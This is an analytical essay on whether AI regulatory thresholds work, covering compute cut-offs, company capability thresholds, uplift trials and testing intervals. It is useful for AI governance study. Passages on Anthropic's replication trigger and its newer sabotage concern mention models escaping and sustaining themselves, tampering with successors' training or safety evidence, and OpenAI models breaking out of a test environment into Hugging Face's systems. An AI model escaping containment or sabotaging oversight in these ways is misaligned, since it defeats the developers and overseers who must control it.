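Outsiders find it hard to tell which models have crossed a compute threshold. Epoch AI considers its estimates high-precision for only nine of the 33 entries and labels ten speculative, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where a developer has published too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

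The forecast of a manageable number looks better if one counts companies rather than models. The 33 models came from 12 developers. That is more than a handful, but a regulator can keep in touch with 12 companies, and much of what it has to check (security, incident reporting, testing methods) is shared by all of a company's models. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that the requests went to leading laboratories and to more than 30 other providers. The number of models will matter more once officials have to evaluate them one by one, which is harder than sending questions.

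### Capable models below the line

The second forecast, that dangerous models will be large, came into doubt within months of the AI Act becoming law. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule as before, training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o, which V3 rivalled on many standard tests, took 3.8 × 10^25, more than ten times as much.

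V3 was close to the most advanced models, which are the Act's standard of comparison, though this doesn't show that it was dangerous. The Commission's power to designate individual models would have been of limited use, because DeepSeek let anyone download the weights and no later EU decision could have recalled the copies.

A second difficulty is that developers improve models after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar improvements can be worth as much as multiplying the training computation by 5 to 20. If training computation grows fivefold a year, that equals one to nearly two years of growth, yet these improvements typically added only about 1 percent to the total computation. Two models can therefore have the same official compute figure and differ greatly in what they can do.

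The EU's rule on modified models has the same problem. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported in 2025 that the AI Office knew of no modification large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties. The rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork. It is sensible if modifications that use little computation add little risk, but the estimates Heim and Koessler cite suggest that some of them add a lot of capability.

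Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, has since become a bigger part of training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses pre-training computation as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the computation spent running a model have both grown in importance. A law can account for reinforcement learning by counting the computation it uses, as the EU and California do. Heim and Koessler's narrower count would have missed a growing amount of that computation.

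Training totals don't include the computation a model uses when it answers a question. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 uses about 8 × 10^15 operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. It could do this a billion times before the total came near 10^25. One user with a hard problem could pay for a thousand times as much reasoning as usual, and the computation would still be negligible compared with the training run. Even if developers counted it carefully, it would be too small to matter under a threshold high enough to single out large training runs.

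Developers could try to avoid a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, officials also count the computation used to make the larger model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This works best when one company makes both models, because a company that trains its model on answers bought from a rival may not know how much computation went into the model that produced them.

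New models can also use less computation than the ones they replace. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10^25 operations and that Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the next generation, took 1.6 × 10^25. Both are still above the European threshold. Epoch AI also concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which it lists at 6.4 × 10^25. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 was below the 10^26 threshold that California adopted the month after the model's release, though it was OpenAI's best public model. This is far from certain, because an error of the usual size would put GPT-4.5 itself above the threshold. Even so, the leading company's main product can be close enough to the threshold that its status is unclear.

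Thresholds also cover models that need little scrutiny. Training Inflection-2, a 2023 model, took about 10^25 operations. A company that trained an equally capable model the same way today would have to notify the Commission and then explain that the model was years behind the most capable ones. As training gets cheaper, more companies will be in this position.

### Is computation a good enough proxy?

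Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that training computation was a poor guide to risk and that thresholds based on it could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the purpose of thresholds. They thought a threshold should serve only as a first filter, identifying models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models' capabilities would then determine which safeguards they need. If officials impose precautions based on computation alone, Heim and Koessler argued, developers should be able to drop those precautions once they prove unnecessary.

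They also pointed to practical advantages that no rival measure had. The figure is available in advance and easy to calculate, and a cloud provider could check it without seeing the company's secrets. Cutting the computation to avoid the rule normally makes the model worse. Measured capabilities and effective compute track danger more closely, but they are much harder to establish, and capabilities can't be tested until a model exists.

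The filter argument works well for harmless models above the threshold, since their developers only have to do some unnecessary paperwork and testing. It works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never receive closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler reply that algorithms improve gradually, so regulators can adjust the threshold before it becomes too outdated, and that other laws cover some risks from small models. Their defence therefore depends on how quickly officials act.

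Heim's view shifted somewhat within a year. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote with three others for the Commission's research service, says that the link between pre-training computation and capability has weakened. It attributes this to reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data and models that learn by playing against themselves. The study still describes computation as the best measure available before release, but recommends that officials use it only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to follow a fixed level of capability as algorithms improve. It adds that its recommendation would probably have been different a year earlier.

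Hooker correctly predicted how quickly training compute would weaken as a measure of capability, though Heim and Koessler were right that nobody had a better measure to apply before training. On the evidence since 2024, training compute is a decent way to identify the companies most likely to build the next leading model. It gives much less assurance about models below the threshold, but the EU relies on it for that assurance whenever it exempts those models from the extra duties.

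### Thresholds that move with the frontier

If the aim is to find the leading models, a threshold can be set relative to them. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which a regulator would check the largest model so far every three months and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much computation. The median number of models covered stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028 (last row of the table), while the number above the fixed thresholds keeps rising. The intervals are wide, from 6 to 35, but officials could plan their staffing around such a steady median.

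The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the Act set the threshold at 10^25 "to capture the most advanced models". This suggests that the threshold has a relative aim, which its fixed number has served less and less well since it was written.

A relative threshold implies its own forecast, that a model becomes safe enough to ignore once others have overtaken it by a wide margin. Grok 4 is the largest known training run, so a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run's compute would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and only six of those 25 reach that level. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 would both fall below it. If the largest run's compute grew fivefold a year, a new model that matched the record would drop out of scope 17 months later, even if its capabilities had not changed.

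A relative threshold stops covering a model once enough better ones exist. This suits only risks that society can adapt to, for example by using the newest models to repair the software flaws that older ones can find. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would be just as dangerous after five better models had appeared. A law could therefore combine a relative threshold with one tied to a fixed degree of danger, and cover any model that met either.

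Applying the rule also requires knowing the size of the largest run, which companies now tend to keep secret. A developer planning a model can't be sure whether the rule will apply, because that depends on what its competitors train in the meantime. And one company could exempt its rivals from regulation by training a much larger model.

Ranking systems by performance makes it unnecessary to know how much computation anyone used. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. They acknowledge that this definition could cover very few systems if test scores improve more slowly, and that a specialised model could be dangerous while scoring poorly on general tests.

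### Revenue and spending tests

Tests based on money are common in regulation because, as Brundage and colleagues note, they are easy to administer and companies can predict the result. They rely on the forecast that dangerous models will come from rich companies. For now, tests based on cost and tests based on computation would cover much the same developers. The Commission's 2024 explanations put the cost of a training run at 10^25 operations in the tens of millions of euros, and Belfield expected leading runs to cost billions, putting them out of reach of start-ups and universities.

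Training compute and its cost will diverge over time. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. If that continues, the chips for a given amount of training will cost a tenth as much in a little under six years, even without better algorithms. A fixed compute threshold would then apply to much poorer organisations, for whom the regulatory burden would be heavier. Heim and Koessler give this as one reason to raise thresholds.

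A spending threshold allows more computation as chips improve, so it protects small developers better than a computation threshold does. But it still falls behind the largest training runs. Their cost has been growing 3.5-fold a year, so it rises tenfold in about 22 months, compared with 17 months for computation. Switching from a fixed computation threshold to a fixed spending threshold would give legislators about five more months before the largest runs exceeded it tenfold.

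Revenue tests instead measure whether a company can afford to comply. They miss well-funded laboratories that have no products to sell, and they can cover a retailer with billions in sales if it trains a modest model just above the compute threshold. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to companies that meet both tests, so those duties will not cover a dangerous model if either test's forecast is wrong.

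## What capability thresholds assume about order and testing

A company can apply a capability threshold only by testing the model, and the tests have to be indirect because the company cannot, for example, let volunteers build a biological weapon to see whether the model helps. Getting from a feared harm to a decision about safeguards takes five things, each of which adds a forecast: a threat model, a list of precursor capabilities, proxy tests, a judgement about the results, and safeguards that suit the danger.

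### From a feared harm to a safeguard

One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when the company first tightened its safeguards, which uses threat models to describe who might cause harm and how. For its lower threshold on weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic imagined people with an undergraduate science degree, some funding and up to a year to spend, and asked how much more they could achieve with the AI model than with the online resources of 2023. Evaluators also had to argue that they had not left out any other substantial threat. This approach implies a forecast that the listed dangers will arrive before any unlisted ones.

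Evaluators then look for the abilities that such a person would need from the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring the agent, enhancing it, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. Language models help mostly with planning and the parts of enhancement that depend on information. Testing for these abilities gives a warning only if a model can't be dangerous without them.

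Evaluations use proxy tests instead of the real tasks. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) suggested starting with a simple multiple-choice test and moving on to harder ones only if the model did well. Anterola and colleagues find that most existing tests cover planning and part of enhancement, while formulation and delivery, which have the highest potential consequences, lack agreed tests. Testers also have to bring out everything the model can do, so Anthropic required them to use versions without safety training and to allow for the tools and prompts a real attacker would have. But in October 2024 the company disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026).

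Someone must then decide what the test results mean. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance, but the company dropped that approach in October 2024 because such tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. Staff instead had to argue that the model was far enough below the threshold, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether the argument was strong enough. If it was not, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, but it works only if the two senior managers will reject a weak argument even when that delays a release.

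The safeguards also imply a forecast. Anthropic's stricter set, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), was meant to stop misuse of the model and theft of its weights by terrorists, criminals and most other attackers, but not by states that targeted Anthropic specifically. The company left those states out because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not help them much. If a model became useful to a state weapons programme before it was useful to amateurs, and the tests missed this, the safeguards would not have been designed to stop theft by the states it could help.

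### The dangers that companies expected first

Anthropic's 2023 policy had two triggers for ASL-3. One was a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, with biological weapons as the first area of work. The other was early signs that a model could replicate itself, which meant acquiring resources and surviving without human help. Anthropic wrote that it had concentrated on the dangers it thought "most likely to arise first", provided it also expected to test for them reasonably well. It therefore stated its forecast of which dangers would come first, but the list also reflects what seemed testable, so it could have left out an early danger that nobody knew how to test for.

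The replication trigger was unusually precise. A model would meet it by succeeding at 50 percent of a published list of tasks, if necessary after extra training that cost less than 1 percent of what the original training cost. Anthropic thought that even a model that met the trigger would be unlikely to survive in the real world or get past simple security measures.

In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint. A model that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours would now prompt more tests and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not require the safeguards themselves. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and now believed that abilities at the original level did not call for ASL-3. It had revised its view of how dangerous these abilities were, but did not say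 when it expected models to have them.

By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had no threshold for replication. The nearest replacement concerns models that could sabotage the work of an organisation that relies on them. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with evidence about their safety. In 2023 the company worried about a model escaping and sustaining itself, but it now worries more about a model that stays in place and has extensive access. This revision seems reasonable, because a company that hands much of its work to models gives them opportunities for sabotage whether or not they could survive elsewhere. But the earlier concern had some basis. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 showed some of the skills that replication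 would require, although they are not publicly known to have set up independent copies of themselves.

Anthropic's 2023 policy named cyberattacks as a form of misuse and promised work on threat models. In 2025 the company listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation, but set no threshold. It argued that the right level was unclear and that evidence might show stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, dropped the category, and no later revision restored it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both kept cyber thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm a model is expected to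 cause.

Two models released in April 2026 show the effect of this difference. Anterola and colleagues compare results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in none. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and opened a restricted-access programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's definition, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could still take precautions with the model, but it had not committed to any in advance.

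The ten attempts per model don't show that Mythos Preview was the better attacker. If the two models were equally good and had eight successes between them, a gap this wide would appear by chance about one time in six. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is firmer, because the corresponding chance is about one in 90. It suggests a large jump in ability between two Anthropic models in a short time.

Leaving cyber out made sense only if cyber abilities would arrive late, or if Anthropic could respond well without deciding how in advance. The abilities did not arrive late. Anthropic may have been able to respond well anyway, but a commitment made in advance is supposed to mean that outsiders don't have to trust it to do so. Cyber was also the easiest of these dangers to measure, because a tester can get a fairly clear answer by letting a model attack a fake company network. Yet Anthropic ended up with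 a formal threshold for biology, where tests are much less direct, and none for cyber.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) explained why it had rewritten its policy, and conceded that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Biology was its main example of this "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high.

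A test can stop being useful without anyone making a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in five is dangerous and that 99 percent of dangerous models pass a biology test. If only 10 percent of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to 71 percent. If 90 percent of harmless models pass, it raises that probability only to 22 percent. Failing would still be strong evidence that a model is safe, but the leading models no longer fail.

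Test results are even harder to interpret because an attack has several stages. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each. If a model raises the chance of successful planning from 20 to 80 percent, and the chance of completing everything else is one in a thousand, the overall chance quadruples from 0.02 to 0.08 percent, but the attack will still almost certainly fail. Anterola and colleagues add that this kind of calculation can also understate the risk, because an attacker who can't obtain or deliver an agent in one way may find another. If two independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one will work. A test of biological knowledge doesn't measure the physical obstacles or the ways around them.

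Trials with human participants are meant to provide better evidence by measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. According to the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models, people using Claude Opus 4 did 1.82 times as well as those without it, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Anthropic had treated a doubling as the signal for concern. The later Opus 4.6 produced a smaller uplift than Opus 4.5.

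These figures are weak evidence, because the groups were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals for the ratios. If a trial had ten people in each group, and individual scores typically differed from their group's average by 40 percent of that average, a measured uplift of 1.97 would have a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.8. Reliably telling 1.97 from 2.00 would take more than 5,000 people in each group. So Opus 4.5's true uplift might have been well above the signal or well below it. The lower figure for Opus 4.6 doesn't show that the newer model was less useful to an attacker, because differences between the groups could easily have produced it.

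Anthropic also supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, which comes closer to the task that matters. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A nine-month trial can give good evidence about a model that most users have already abandoned. Unless models improve slowly, more careful testing therefore reduces uncertainty about the tested model but increases uncertainty about newer ones.

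The choice of baseline adds to the confusion. Anthropic measured its models against the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI measures its own against the tools of 2021. Both companies wanted a fixed baseline so that a model would not seem harmless just because its rivals were equally dangerous. But people in a comparison group now have to work without tools they use every day, and Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

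### When companies treated thresholds as reached

The companies still had to make decisions about biology during this period, and they mostly took precautions without claiming that a model was dangerous. The table lists the main cases, most of them from Anterola and colleagues.

| Date | Model | Danger | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Biology, lower threshold | Treated as reached, provisionally and as a precaution |
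| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Biology and related weapons | Reached an early-warning alert, set below the threshold itself |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Biology, "High" | Treated as reached, without "definitive evidence" |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Biology and related weapons | Assessed as below the threshold |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Biology and cyber, "High" | Treated as High for biology, classified as High for cyber after tests |
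| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Biology, lower threshold | Precaution maintained |

The biology entries record what companies could not rule out, so they don't show when models became able to help an amateur make a weapon. An early-warning alert is also a weaker claim than a crossed threshold, because Google DeepMind designed it to go off while there was still time to prepare. The cyber decision about GPT-5.5 is the clearest example of a model meeting a threshold because of what it did in a test. Anthropic's strongest precaution came later, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

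Anthropic's expectations about timing compare well with this record. In September 2023 it wrote that the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two", and it activated the safeguards 20 months later. In July 2023 Amodei had told a US Senate committee that there was a substantial risk of AI systems supplying the missing pieces for a large-scale biological attack within two to three years. In April 2024 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that ASL-3 could easily come that year or the next, and ASL-4 at any time from 2025 to 2028.

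But it is hard to count his forecast as fully correct. He told the Senate about a capability, but in May 2025 his company could only say that it could no longer show the capability was absent. Under the policy of the time, he was also one of the two people who decided whether a model counted as having crossed a threshold. He may have been honest, but outsiders learn less from a successful forecast when the forecaster helps decide whether it came true. The forecast about ASL-4 can't be scored, because Anthropic had left that level largely undefined and in 2026 stopped specifying safeguards for future levels in this way.

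Independent experts expected progress to be much slower. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of biosecurity specialists and forecasters with strong records. Most participants thought an AI model would not match a team of top virologists on a test of solving practical laboratory problems until 2030 or later. When the institute checked existing models with the makers of the test, it found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already appeared to have done so.

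The typical expert in the survey put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent a year, and thought it would rise to 1.5 percent once a model could do this well on the test. If they were right about the consequences, the risk rose fivefold about five years earlier than they expected. But they may have overestimated what the test shows, since a model that can answer virologists' questions may still be of limited use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The zone of ambiguity makes it hard to tell which is the case. Either way, a regulator who had relied on their forecasts to decide when to start preparing would have started after a model reached this score, and possibly after the risk had risen.

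### Did the thresholds work?

Defenders of the frameworks can fairly say that precaution was part of the design. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic predicted "a substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule out the risk, and would adopt the safeguards anyway. The May revision changed only a note about insiders, so the footnote dates from March 2025 or earlier and was not invented to excuse the decision on Opus 4. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that it had met the ASL-3 standard alone and at reasonable cost, which strengthens the case for acting before the evidence is complete.

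Critics can reply that a threshold was supposed to do more than tell one company when to add filters. Anthropic had hoped that reaching one would produce evidence it could use to persuade governments and other developers to act too. In February 2026 it admitted that this had mostly not happened, because its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by others. Being unable to rule out that a model had reached a threshold was enough to justify Anthropic's own spending, but it gave a sceptical competitor or minister little reason to act. Much of the policy's purpose depended on this forecast, and it failed. Anthropic had expressed it as a hope, so it is fairer to call it a necessary forecast than a prediction.

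Precaution also changed what the threshold measured. The 2023 policy was meant to take effect when a model approached a dangerous ability. By 2025, the safeguards took effect when the quick tests stopped being informative, which could happen long before a model became dangerous or shortly after. Such a policy works only if the tests become uninformative before models become dangerous and the safeguards are practical to adopt at that point. No public evidence shows that the first condition failed in the case of amateurs making biological weapons. The second held for ASL-3, but Anthropic doubts that it will hold for more capable models, whose safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone.

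Until May 2026, Anthropic's higher biological threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7 that "many models already" gave such help if the wording was taken at face value. Anthropic considered that reading too literal, concluded that Opus 4.7 did not pass the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. The revised threshold, adopted the following month, requires a model to stand in for one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

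The new wording is better because "significant help" could describe a good textbook, whereas replacing a scarce specialist is a specific and alarming capability. Anthropic also plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses when a model reaches the new threshold. But it handled ambiguity in opposite ways at the two levels. It treated an unclear case as a crossing at the lower threshold, where the safeguards were manageable, but when its earlier policy called for much more demanding safeguards at the higher one, it decided that the threshold meant something other than what its wording suggested. Both decisions may have been right, but an outsider can't tell whether the correction was sensible or just convenient, especially since Anthropic now says that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which tests will determine whether a model has reached the threshold.

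So the precautions of 2025 were good safety decisions based on poor measurements, and companies should report the decision and the measurement separately. When a company treats a threshold as reached, it could publish its estimate of the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, and describe a result that would change its mind. If a company had put this probability at 10 percent for one model and 60 percent for the next, governments would have learned much more than from two identical precautionary announcements. Later evidence could also show whether the company's estimates were accurate.

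## What testing intervals and safety buffers assume about pace

A safety test describes a model as it was on the day of the test. Until the next test, the developer relies on a forecast that no dangerous capabilities will emerge, either in a new model or through better tools and training for the old one. The developer can reduce the risk of relying on this forecast by testing more often or keeping a larger safety buffer.

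### The intervals companies chose

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements made after the main training run. It set the safety buffer at a sixfold increase in effective compute. In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised a buffer to cover the gap between tests but didn't specify its size.

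Anthropic's buffer had to be larger than its interval. If a model only just passed and the next test came after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a further increase of 1.5 times (6 divided by 4) would produce a dangerous model. Anthropic would have to install its safeguards before then.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept its rule of testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, and dropped the fixed safety buffer. Effective compute would have to grow 256-fold a year to quadruple within three months, so under the 2023 policy the next test would almost always have been due by the calendar. With a six-month interval, the fourfold increase comes first if growth exceeds 16-fold a year. At any slower rate, the change allowed Anthropic to test half as often.

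The 2026 rewrite introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess its models together. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. No interval in the policy now depends on effective compute.

When progress speeds up, tests required at each fourfold increase in effective compute happen sooner, but tests scheduled by the calendar don't. For models that Anthropic has not released, the 2026 policy therefore depends more on a forecast of pace than the 2023 policy did.

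### How long a buffer lasts

An example in Anthropic's current policy can be used to convert these multiples into months. If training computation and algorithmic efficiency each grew threefold a year, effective compute would grow ninefold a year. If the rate of progress doubled, two years of growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic uses these numbers to explain what it means by doubling, not as measurements of actual growth.

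The lead-time formula, ln B / ln G, converts these growth rates into times.

| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a fourfold increase | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time for a sixfold increase | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Increase in three months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| Increase in six months | 3-fold | 9-fold |

At ninefold growth a year, a developer that tested every six months and kept a sixfold buffer would have at least 3.8 months after a failed test to install safeguards. At 81-fold growth a year, the buffer would run out before the next test. If the developer instead tested after every fourfold increase, the test would come before the danger, but only by about a month.

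Safeguards like Anthropic's take longer than that to build. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that its teams were already building the ASL-3 protections, and it activated them in May 2025, so the work took at least seven months. The protections were ready for Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic had started before its test results required them. If it had waited, testing every six months with a sixfold buffer would have given it between 3.8 and 9.8 months to build them at ninefold annual growth, which might not have been enough. At 81-fold annual growth, it would have had at most 4.9 months.

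Progress may already have sped up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). If the earlier rate was equivalent to ninefold growth in effective compute a year, a sixfold buffer would now last between 3.3 and 7.5 months. Outsiders will find it hard to narrow that range because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

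### Pace measured in time horizons

Outsiders can't observe a company's effective compute, but they can test its public models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50 percent time horizon for this purpose. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

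METR estimated in 2025 that the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, in six months. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, which raises the six-month factor to 2.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, which raises the factor to 3.2.

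Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint for autonomous work covered software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model's time horizon has to double twice to go from two hours to eight, which takes 14 months at the 2025 rate and about seven months at the latest rate. A developer that tests every six months could now find a two-hour horizon in one test and a six-hour horizon in the next.

Individual releases can move faster than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), reports a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Three months is the shortest interval in any of the policies above, and the horizon more than doubled in less time than that. But the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to challenge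 it. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers 13 months of progress.

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours, which by March seemed much too conservative. Kinniment and colleagues now report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That is close to the January forecast, but they used a harder set of tasks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

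The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That shift is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months of progress at the latest rate. If a rule uses a horizon as its threshold, the estimated date of crossing it could therefore be off by nearly the gap between tests. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks; if they were, the doubling time could change too.

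Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This may have exaggerated progress while models' horizons were in the two-to-30-minute range, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the longest horizon was already about an hour.

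A more serious doubt is whether software tasks show how quickly the dangers are approaching. METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google published for their own internal work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did.

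The comparison suggests that a fast doubling time on tidy tasks may not carry over to messy ones. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, since Naam is criticizing the extrapolations. Cyberattacks are closer to tidy tasks because an attacker can quickly see whether an attempt has worked, so a developer worried about them should plan for the fast rate. There is no comparable measure of pace for biological weapons. A six-month interval could be too long for cyberattacks and reasonable for biological weapons, but developers have usually set one interval for all dangers.

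### A buffer that Anthropic could not measure

In its October 2024 review of its compliance with its policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It said it had relied on observation and rough estimates because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". The new policy called only for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect test results. Anthropic still described a precise buffer as a goal, but thought the science of evaluation was not mature enough to provide one.

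Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Its forecast of smooth improvement is therefore explicit. But a dangerous ability can appear suddenly even when the skills behind it improve gradually. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts. If, for simplicity, every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model that succeeded at each step 90 percent of the time would complete the whole attack about 3 percent of the time. Raising its success rate at each step to 98.4 percent would raise the overall rate to 60 percent.

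A developer that tracked only completed attacks would see almost no warning before the jump. Measuring success at each step as well would give it data to extrapolate from, which is a practical reason to report partial progress on long tasks.

### Frequent tests or better tests

Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval between its tests because testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. In one round, the teams finished three days late and used the extra time to improve how they brought out the model's abilities. Anthropic counted the delay as a breach of its policy but thought it had improved the results.

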